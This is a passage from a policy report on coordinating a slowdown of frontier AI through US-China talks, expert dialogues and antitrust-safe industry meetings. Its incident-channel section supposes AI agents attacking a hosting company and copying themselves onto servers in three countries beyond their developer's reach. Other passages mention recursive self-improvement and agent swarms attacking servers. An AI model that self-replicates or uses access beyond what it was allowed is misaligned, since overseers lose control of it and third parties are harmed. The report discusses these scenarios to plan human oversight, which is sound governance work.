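Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues that a coalition cannot inspect the places where much of the risk lies, and that outsiders have little reason to obey rules they did not help write. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections, by contrast, included rivals as well as friends. Ryan admits that efforts to establish inspections can fail, as in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention after a decade of negotiations. He takes this as a reason to begin work on verification early.

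Chip controls may also reduce the coalition's leverage over time. Chinese commentators argue that more controls will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). Bessent himself said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own. If China succeeds, it will use fewer American chips that suppliers could withhold or track.

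Democracies could agree on a slowdown of a few weeks or months by themselves, since it would use up only part of their lead, but a year-long pause would probably need China. Talks with Beijing are slow, so they should start at the same time as talks among democracies. The democracies' agreement could also call for a review if a developer outside it comes within, say, two months of the frontier. Independent evaluators should measure that gap, because companies that wanted to restart would have a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress.

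### Three formats and their legal limits

Governments can talk officially, experts can meet unofficially, or companies can contact one another directly. Diplomats call the unofficial kind "track two".

| Format | What participants can discuss | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Official talks | Incident notices, intelligence, treaty commitments, export controls if both sides agree | Speak for companies that have not agreed to anything |
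| Expert talks | Published research, hypothetical accidents, draft definitions, ways to verify a limit | Commit a government or company, or disclose secret or controlled technology |
| Company contacts | Published safety methods, general lessons from incidents, emergency contacts | Share controlled technology, or agree on limits without antitrust advice |

American export rules can treat explaining controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if the conversation takes place in the United States. Published research is generally exempt. Since 2023, China's counter-espionage law has covered documents and data that bear on national security and interests, a category vague enough to make an engineer nervous about describing a computing cluster. A convener of expert or company talks should therefore circulate papers in advance, have lawyers from both countries clear them, and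 keep the discussion to published work and hypothetical cases. For example, participants could discuss how an inspector might check a hypothetical data centre instead of describing a real one.

Direct contact between companies is the least developed of the three. Before the September summit, Nikkei reported that Washington intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). A request from both governments would give companies some political protection, but it would not remove the legal limits.

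### What Pugwash achieved

The classic unofficial channel began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. They attended as individuals, so they could try out ideas there and at later conferences without committing their governments.

At a 1962 conference, American and Soviet scientists suggested using sealed, automatic seismic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. Both governments took it seriously, but they could not settle their political dispute over how many on-site inspections to allow as well, so the 1963 test ban treaty left underground tests legal.

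Historians also give Pugwash some credit for the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had dismissed such limits in 1967. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that meetings with American scientists helped Soviet scientists persuade their leaders that missile defences would feed the arms race. Cost and technical failures were also reasons to accept limits, so it is hard to say how much the meetings contributed. More broadly, Evangelista argues that outsiders found it hard to reach Soviet leaders but could have a large effect once they did. This suggests choosing Chinese participants partly for their access to officials.

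### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The nearest equivalent in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. It began in England in 2023 and continued in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

The Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The Venice statement that September called for international agreements on emergency preparedness and for research into verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants asked developers to provide evidence that powerful systems are safe before deploying them.

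Scientists from both countries had agreed on a limit to recursive self-improvement two years before Anthropic's essay. However, the wording leaves a large gap, because a company could approve a new training run with one click and let its agents do the rest. A follow-up meeting could discuss how much a person must understand before their approval counts. The statements did not bind any developer or require any to explain publicly why it accepted or rejected them.

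### What Chinese companies have promised

Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed domestic commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect the models from theft and be more open about them.

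The domestic commitments resemble Western ones in many respects, but do not include a threshold at which a company must stop. A convener could ask the 17 companies whether they would add one, and what evidence about American companies they would need first. Answering in writing through an independent institute would avoid most of the difficulties of a face-to-face meeting.

### The official talks of 2026

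American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue restarted after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) had recommended that the two governments first build a common understanding instead of negotiating specific outcomes.

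China proposed that Bessent and a vice finance minister lead the talks. Expectations were low because neither ministry specialises in AI, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. By July, China wanted technical rather than political talks (Quartz, 2026). But economic and trade officials led both delegations when they met in New York on 20 September. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. The US trade representative said that chip export controls, the issue Beijing most wanted to reopen, were not open to negotiation.

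On 24 September, before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump wrote of AI that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Late the next day the White House announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, and China confirmed both on 26 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives almost the same terms as the White House, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. Nearly two months later the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

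Experts could help to fill that gap by working through three cases and recommending who should call whom, and how soon:

- An American developer's agents attack a hosting company, as OpenAI's did. Nobody is hurt, but some of the company's customers are Chinese.
- Someone steals the weights of a frontier model, and the developer does not know who.
- A Chinese developer's agents copy themselves onto servers in three countries, and the developer cannot find every copy.

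On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be useful for a shared danger test, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

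Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments described the result differently. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it did not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

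Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. Bessent also said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that a proposal to slow down was another way to preserve that lead. The 2026 talks have given the two governments a useful way to warn each other, but they provide almost no evidence that either would accept a limit on its own developers.

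### Other states with a claim to a seat

**The European Union** has a large market and an AI law that applies to foreign companies selling there. That gives it influence over the release of models, but much less over what an American company trains and uses internally. A brake on recursive self-improvement would mostly have to limit internal use.

Countries with their own AI developers could undermine a limit by staying outside it. France has Mistral, for instance, Canada has Cohere, and Britain is home to Google DeepMind. The case for including Taiwan and the Netherlands is that their cooperation would make it easier to keep track of computing power. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them.

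Countries without frontier developers bear the risks of frontier models but have little say over them. At the India summit in February 2026, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that small states cannot dictate rules for AI built elsewhere but can turn science into policy and invest in testing. Her Malaysian counterpart, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Some of these countries do have leverage. Malaysia, for example, hosts large data centres, so inspectors checking a cap on computing might need its permission.

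The 60-seat plan has eight seats for officials. The convener could offer two each to the United States and China, one to the EU, one to a country that makes chips or chipmaking machines, and two to countries without frontier developers. If the Chinese government declines, its seats should stay open and not go to a Chinese academic as a stand-in.

### What large open forums produce

The discussion with Teo and Deo was an hour-long session at the India summit, organised by AI Safety Connect, which brings policymakers, companies and researchers together. Mathias Cormann, head of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gave priority to coordinated transparency and incident reporting. He saw a need for occasional pauses for testing but rejected the idea of a single fix. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wanted a slowdown in the race to superintelligence.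 The speakers planned more research, testing tools and meetings, but did not settle how long a pause should last or who would call one.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6–7 July, was far larger. All 193 member states could take part, alongside companies, civil society and researchers. Six months of consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser who emphasised adoption and economic growth, and the EU warned against a race to the bottom.

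A 40-member scientific panel presented its first report in Geneva but made no policy recommendations, to avoid politicising its evidence. Tanner and colleagues record that some participants in a later expert discussion saw Geneva as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. Both views can be right, because the forum revealed a disagreement about priorities that a meeting of five developers would have missed, but two days was too little time for 193 states to draft a limit on training.

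Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council in September that AI safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. If a Western agreement on AI restraint offers these governments only restrictions, China's organisation will look more attractive. The Non-Proliferation Treaty addressed a similar problem by promising access to peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Developers could offer subsidised access to models that had passed safety tests, along with help in defending hospitals and banks against AI-assisted attacks.

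The next UN session is due in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised a later one. A convener could bring a finished draft there and ask governments what they would need in return for supporting it, so it should start writing before the session.

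## Keeping talks between competitors lawful

Before rival developers can help write such a draft, their lawyers will ask whether they may discuss it at all. Antitrust law (competition law in Europe) restricts agreements between competitors, and an agreement to slow down together resembles the kind that courts treat most harshly. Good motives are a weak defence. The legal risk depends mostly on what the companies promise one another, so a convener can lower it considerably by how it designs the talks.

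### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court decided in 1911 that the law covers only unreasonable restraints. Breaking it can be a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison for an individual, although the Justice Department normally prosecutes only blatant cases such as price-fixing. Customers can also sue for three times what they lost. If a six-month pause cost ten million subscribers $1 a month each in lost value, they would lose $60 million and be awarded $180 million, all of which they could collect from just one of the companies that agreed to it.

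A court first asks whether the companies agreed on anything. Section 1 does not apply to a company acting alone, so a developer can decide by itself to stop training without violating it. Similar behaviour by several companies does not violate it either unless they agreed to it. Since a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest an agreement.

However, competitors can form an agreement without signing anything or meeting in secret. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema manager wrote to eight film distributors asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The letter listed all eight names, so each distributor knew the others had received it, and they largely complied. The Supreme Court held that competitors can form a conspiracy by accepting an invitation to join a common plan. Even an invitation that nobody accepts can lead to enforcement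 action. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, settled with Valassis, an advertising company that had used a call with investors to tell its only rival how the two could end a price war.

If there was an agreement, the court decides how closely to examine it. Some types are illegal in themselves ("per se"), including fixing prices, dividing up customers and limiting output. The companies then lose without a chance to justify what they did. Courts weigh most other agreements under the "rule of reason":

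1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
2. The companies show that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

Limits on output are in the stricter group because customers usually pay more or get less when competitors all hold back supply. A joint pause would have a similar effect. If five developers agree to release nothing for six months, customers wait longer for better models, and no developer has to cut prices in response to a rival's launch. Felstead therefore sees a risk that a court would condemn a pause automatically.

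The developers could reply that a pause in training takes no existing product off the market. Courts usually condemn automatically only the kinds of arrangement they know well, and they have seen few agreements to slow research. This is a reasonable argument for applying the rule of reason, but an agreement can still fail under that rule. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied it to limits on televised college football, because sports leagues need some cooperation to exist, and struck the limits down.

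### The safety defence that failed in 1978

In its code of ethics, the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would tempt engineers to do cheap, hasty work that endangered the public. The trial judge rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real.

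In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court agreed with that approach. Under the rule of reason, a court asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether competition is good for the public. The Court called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It said an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute", so an industry that thinks competition is too dangerous has to persuade Congress to change the law.

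AI developers therefore could not legally justify a pause just by proving that their models were dangerous. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the developers. But a badly designed bridge also endangers people who didn't hire the engineer. The developers would do better to argue that cooperation helps competition. A common test for AI agents, for instance, might let customers compare products they would otherwise be afraid to buy. The Court left room for professional rules that promote competition in this way, though this argument is much weaker for a pause than for a shared test.

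### Why stronger commitments carry more risk

Felstead finds little antitrust risk in voluntary coordinated pausing, since each company decides for itself. A scheme in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor is riskier, because one company's failed test still stops another company's work. As in *Interstate Circuit*, separate contracts may not help much if every company signs on the understanding that the rest will too. A formal agreement is riskiest because the developers promise one another that they will cut supply. Felstead's main worry is that the features that make a pause effective (commitment, notification, verification and penalties) are also evidence of an agreement.

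This is especially awkward in an assurance game, where the obvious way to reassure a rival is to say "we will stop if you stop". If the rival accepts, the two have exchanged promises to limit output. A developer can avoid the problem by adopting a limit that applies whatever anyone else does, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait, but companies will accept such a limit only if it puts them at little disadvantage. Companies can also publish their safety policies and admit outside evaluators, which lets rivals see what they are doing without either side making a promise. That makes restraint more believable but doesn't guarantee it.

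The legal risk also deters milder forms of cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests they may have feared that working on unreleased models would draw scrutiny from regulators. The same article discusses OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI can make that promise alone, but if it settled the details with the rival it was meant to help, the two might have an illegal agreement.

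### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between companies and also "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement. Its examples include limiting or controlling "technical development", so the case against a joint slowdown is easier to state in Europe than in the United States. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the rules apply to American developers if their agreement affects competition in Europe.

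Article 101 also exempts some agreements. The companies have to show that their agreement improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that every restriction is indispensable and that the agreement does not eliminate competition. A shared safety test might meet all four conditions, but a pause by every leading developer would have trouble meeting the last.

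### Carmakers that held back together

Carmakers have twice faced legal action for restraining technology together. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over pollution controls. The companies had worked on smog together since the 1950s and shared their patents without charge, apparently for the public good. The department alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing the equipment, and not to install it until all of them were ready. According to the government, they told California in 1964 that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. The state then approved devices made by other firms, and the carmakers fitted their own to the 1966 models. They settled that year without admitting guilt, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement barred them from agreeing to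 delay pollution controls and, for some years, restricted their joint statements to regulators.

The European case concerned AdBlue, a liquid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly between 2009 and 2014. They agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills, which together limit how much of the liquid a car can use. The European Commission found that the companies could have cleaned exhaust better than the law required but had assured one another that they would not compete to do so. In July 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because this was its first cartel decision based only on technical development.

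The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable. They could standardise the filler neck, discuss quality standards for AdBlue and develop dosing software together. AI developers could agree on a format for incident reports or on how to run a danger test, as long as they did not use the same meetings to settle how hard each would compete.

A judge might have more sympathy for AI developers than for the carmakers, because the developers would be holding back a dangerous technology rather than a cleaner one. But they could still repeat the carmakers' mistake. If they agree on four weeks of safety testing before each release, a company that would have tested for ten may stop at four. Any common standard should therefore say that each developer is free to test more and wait longer.

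Competitors can come under antitrust suspicion even when they commit to doing more than the law requires. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen reached an understanding with California to meet stricter emission limits than the federal government planned. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation within weeks and closed it in February 2020 without taking action.

### The Buist lawsuit

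On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. Their central claim is that a joint slowdown reduces the value of what subscribers pay for, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs are seeking triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

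The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* rely on press reports and executives' public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and say that the companies made the deal entirely in public. They also cite the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* as a sign that coordination began earlier.

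Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin work. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew the risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent. If courts accept that reasoning, companies will be reluctant to ask in public whether a safety measure is legal.

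It is less clear what the companies allegedly agreed to. The rivals' endorsements were vague, and the law protects the part of Amodei's essay that appealed to governments. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it describes joint work, but he may have meant only the standards body that the three companies are planning. The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers lost something because of the alleged deal. The delay to OpenAI's Astra model is an obvious candidate, but OpenAI announced the delay before the essay appeared. News coverage up to early December 2026 had not reported a ruling or a settlement.

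The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down alone and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They object to the companies agreeing among themselves to slow down, which they call a "shortcut".

### The request for an exemption

Officials in Washington have been mostly hostile to an antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he feared the regulations would keep out new competitors while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

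The administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their position from challengers. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. That is much broader than the waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations" in Amodei's essay, because permission to talk about safety does not include permission to limit output.

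The exemption request also has critics on the other side of politics. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" and offer the companies a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. They evidently think useful talks can take place without an exemption.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat competitors who agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities for safety's sake. Most of those whose answers appear in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but they welcomed guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another cited the *Professional Engineers* case and warned that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against competition. A third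 thought developers had already shown that they could not be trusted to prevent the risks and wanted regulation instead. These are short comments from a self-selected group, but they suggest that opposition to an exemption goes well beyond the Trump administration.

### The bill in Congress

Some members of Congress had been working on a narrower measure before Amodei's essay. A June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have let companies coordinate a "delay or limitation" if they notified the Attorney General and the FTC. On 23 July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). A House version followed the same day, and AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors.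 Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

The sponsors' main example is foreign companies copying American models by collecting their answers in bulk. Developers notice such attacks first but hesitate to coordinate a response with competitors, according to the one-page summary from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). Supporters have wider uses in mind. In a statement published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI mentioned a serious loss of control over a model and said that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

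The bill would also allow competitors to coordinate "limited delays or restrictions" in response to defined AI security risks, according to a summary by PRIA, a service that tracks legislation. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing, and a court could stop conduct that harmed competition or worsened the security risk. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports the bill and traces its approach to the 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks. Schnabel runs the Law Reform Institute, which campaigned for the bill.

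A short joint delay after a model failed a danger test might qualify, but a year-long cap on research computing would be much harder to describe as limited. The protection is also an "affirmative defence", so a company can still be sued and then has to prove in court that it met the conditions. Its lawyers would, however, have a much better answer to a case like *Buist*. The plaintiffs in that case pointed out in September that Congress had not enacted any exemption.

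### Comparing the lawful routes

| Route | What it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Joint petitioning | Rivals ask a government together for a law or a limit | Does not cover a private deal made while they wait |
| Standard-setting | Common tests, definitions and report formats | Does not cover an agreement on who may release what, or when |
| Agency review letter | The Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a specific plan | Does not bind customers or state attorneys general |
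| Information-sharing law | Exchange of cyber threat information and defences | Does not cover a slowdown |
| New statute | Whatever Congress chooses to protect | Faces strong opposition and may take years |
| Government mandate | A binding limit on every developer | Needs a government willing to impose it |

Developers can already petition the government together. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that competitors may jointly lobby the government, even for a law that would hurt their rivals, unless the lobbying is a sham. The illustrative brief with a 30% limit on capabilities research would therefore be safer if it were about whether a government should impose the limit, rather than whether the developers should adopt it. The discussion could be almost the same, but the developers would have to keep competing until the government acted, and they could not use the petition as cover for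 adopting the limit early.

Lobbying a private standards body does not have the same protection. In 1980 makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring feared that an influential American fire safety code would approve plastic ones. They argued that plastic pipes might give off toxic fumes in a fire, recruited about 230 people to join the private association that wrote the code, and won by four votes. In *Allied Tube* (1988) the Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying. The three developers planning a standards authority for AI would invite the same complaint if they adopted a safety rule that happened to exclude open models. Open membership, balanced voting and published technical reasons would make such a rule easier to defend.

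A review letter suits a plan that the convener can describe in detail, such as the rules of the talks. The Justice Department can take months to issue one, but during the Covid-19 pandemic it and the FTC promised answers on health projects within seven days. One of the Chamber's experts asked for similarly prompt replies on AI. Asking for a letter carries a risk, however, because a company that went ahead after an unfavourable one would look much worse in court than a company that had never asked.

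General guidance from the agencies would help more people. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. In 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines. In response, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for guidance on AI safety and security. Ferguson's record suggests he may be more open to guidance than to an exemption, although guidance would not bind the courts either.

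The 2015 US cybersecurity law lets companies share information about threats and defences without breaking antitrust law. It would probably cover a warning that a particular swarm of AI agents was attacking servers, but it is less clear whether it would cover research into why the swarm had formed. Congress set the law to expire in 2025 and has since extended it, so lawyers should check that it is still in force.

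An older law on joint research also allows qualifying projects to be judged under the rule of reason and limits their liability to ordinary damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would amend it to permit time-limited restrictions tied to a specific safety risk.

A mandate is the only route on the list that could make developers observe a long pause without having to agree to one. If the law requires every developer to stop when a model crosses a threshold, a company that stops is obeying the law, not conspiring with its competitors. Informal encouragement from officials doesn't provide the same protection. In the 1930s large oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to keep it off the market, and later argued that the federal government had known about it and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that officials might have "winked at" the programme, but that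 only Congress could authorise it. If a president informally told AI developers that they should all slow down, their lawyers should ask for the request in a form that Congress has authorised.

One such form may already exist. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and give participants a defence against antitrust claims. It used this power for medical supplies during the pandemic. Nobody has tested whether the power could cover a slowdown in AI, and an administration that talks about AI companies trying to keep out competitors is unlikely to do so.

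For now, a convener should direct its proposals to governments, limit joint technical work to tests and incident reports, and ask the Justice Department to review the rules of the talks. Any binding limit would then come from a government.

### A protocol for the room

Lawyers for each company will have their own requirements, but a convener could start with these rules:

1. **Purpose.** The invitation states that participants are there to give advice and that every developer will decide alone what to do.
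2. **Counsel.** An antitrust lawyer working for the convener attends every session and can stop the discussion at any point. Developers may bring their own lawyers too.
3. **Agenda.** The lawyer approves the agenda and papers a week in advance. Nobody adds a topic on the day.
4. **Forbidden topics.** Participants do not discuss prices, customers or release dates. The same goes for unpublished training schedules, computing budgets and salaries.
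5. **Sensitive data.** Developers send any confidential figures to an independent third party, which may not pass them on.
6. **Minutes.** The convener records who attended, what they discussed and any objections. The lawyer checks the minutes, and the convener keeps them.
7. **Breaks.** The rules apply at meals and in the corridor, and the developers do not set up a private message group.
8. **Replies.** Each developer answers the recommendations separately, by the same deadline and without making its answer depend on anyone else's.

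The third party needs to be careful about what it publishes, because even an average can reveal information about rivals. Suppose five developers report the share of their computing that goes to capabilities research, and the average is 50%. A company whose share is 30% can work out that the other four average 55%, since (5 × 50 − 30) ÷ 4 = 55. With only two developers, each would learn the other's exact figure. The third party should publish a broad range, or wait until the figures are several months old.

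A company will find it harder to show that nothing improper happened at a meeting if there is no record of it. Keeping minutes may worry executives, because plaintiffs can obtain them in a lawsuit, but the plaintiffs in *Buist* are asking a court to infer an agreement from a few public remarks.

The ratings below assume a meeting of American developers and no special exemption.

| Remark | Rating | Reason |
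|---|---|---|
| "Our published test missed one way that agents copy themselves. Here is a better version." | Safe | It improves a safety method and reveals nothing about commercial plans. |
| "We are asking Congress to require a waiting period for every developer. Would you sign the letter?" | Safe | It is joint petitioning, provided nobody agrees to start waiting before the law passes. |
| "About half of our computing goes to capabilities research at the moment." | Risky | It helps rivals to predict how fast the company will move. The third party should hold this figure. |
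| "Any responsible company would stop training if its model failed that test." | Risky | It is an opinion, but rivals could take it as an invitation, and their approval could look like acceptance. |
| "We'll hold our next model until March if you hold yours." | Forbidden | It offers to exchange promises about release dates. |
| "Let's all restrict access for banks in the same week, so that none of us loses them to the others." | Forbidden | It asks competitors to limit supply together and protects each from losing customers. |

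If someone makes a forbidden remark, the lawyer should stop the meeting at once. The other developers should say that they will not discuss the proposal, and the minutes should record this. If the speaker carries on, the others should leave. Staying silent is especially risky under European law, because a company that hears a rival's plans and remains in the market may have to prove that it did not take them into account.

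## Running the sessions and agreeing a text

Talks can be lawful and well balanced and still end without a text that companies will accept. In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, began work on how websites should respond when users ask not to be tracked. It gave up in 2019 because too few companies had adopted the result. In 2024 the European Union started drafting a code of practice for AI developers, and most leading Western developers signed it the following year. The two cases differ in who wrote the text and what would happen if companies rejected it.

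### Do Not Track

Do Not Track is a browser signal that asks websites not to track the user. Consumer groups proposed a Do Not Track list in 2007, modelled on the American register of people who do not want sales calls. Browser makers took up the idea after the FTC backed it in 2010. By the following year there were state and federal bills, according to *Test Cases for Privacy on the Web* (2011). W3C then formed a working group of browser makers, advertisers, privacy advocates and researchers to agree on a common standard.

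The group planned two documents, one defining the signal and one setting out what a website had to do on receiving it. The signal was largely complete by 2013, and all the major browsers eventually included it, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). The other document divided the group. As MediaPost reported, nearly everyone agreed that advertisers should stop using browsing history to target ads at people who had turned the signal on. But advertisers still wanted to collect data for purposes such as market research, while privacy advocates wanted the collection to stop.

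This disagreement was already clear at a workshop in April 2011, where the organisers asked participants to hum for the definition of "tracking" they preferred. The hums split fairly evenly among three definitions. Tene and Hughes (2014), in *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, quote a participant who was dismayed that a decision worth billions of dollars might depend on who hummed louder. W3C had originally given the group until July 2012. By March 2014 it had held 105 conference calls, typically 90 minutes long, and still had no settled definition.

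Microsoft made agreement harder in May 2012 by announcing that its browser would send the signal by default. Advertisers said they would not honour a signal that users had not chosen themselves, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The group agreed in June that browsers should not send the signal by default, but Tene and Hughes think Microsoft's decision may have doomed the talks.

W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013) records that in July 2013 the co-chairs rejected a draft from the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, and built on a June draft instead. One of their criteria was that the standard should significantly change existing practice. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student and privacy advocate, resigned from the group soon afterwards. He complained that it had no credible timetable, no definitive base text and no clear rules on amendments,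 according to AdExchanger's *Jonathan Mayer To ‘Do Not Track’ Working Group*. The alliance left in September. In a poll that autumn, 26 respondents opposed the leaders' plan for continuing, Consumer Watchdog reported.

The remaining members carried on for another five years. In the notice closing the group in January 2019, Jia (2019) explained that "adoption has not proceeded".

### The EU Code of Practice

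The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, to document their models and respect copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the loss of human control. The Code of Practice sets out in detail how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still obey the Act.

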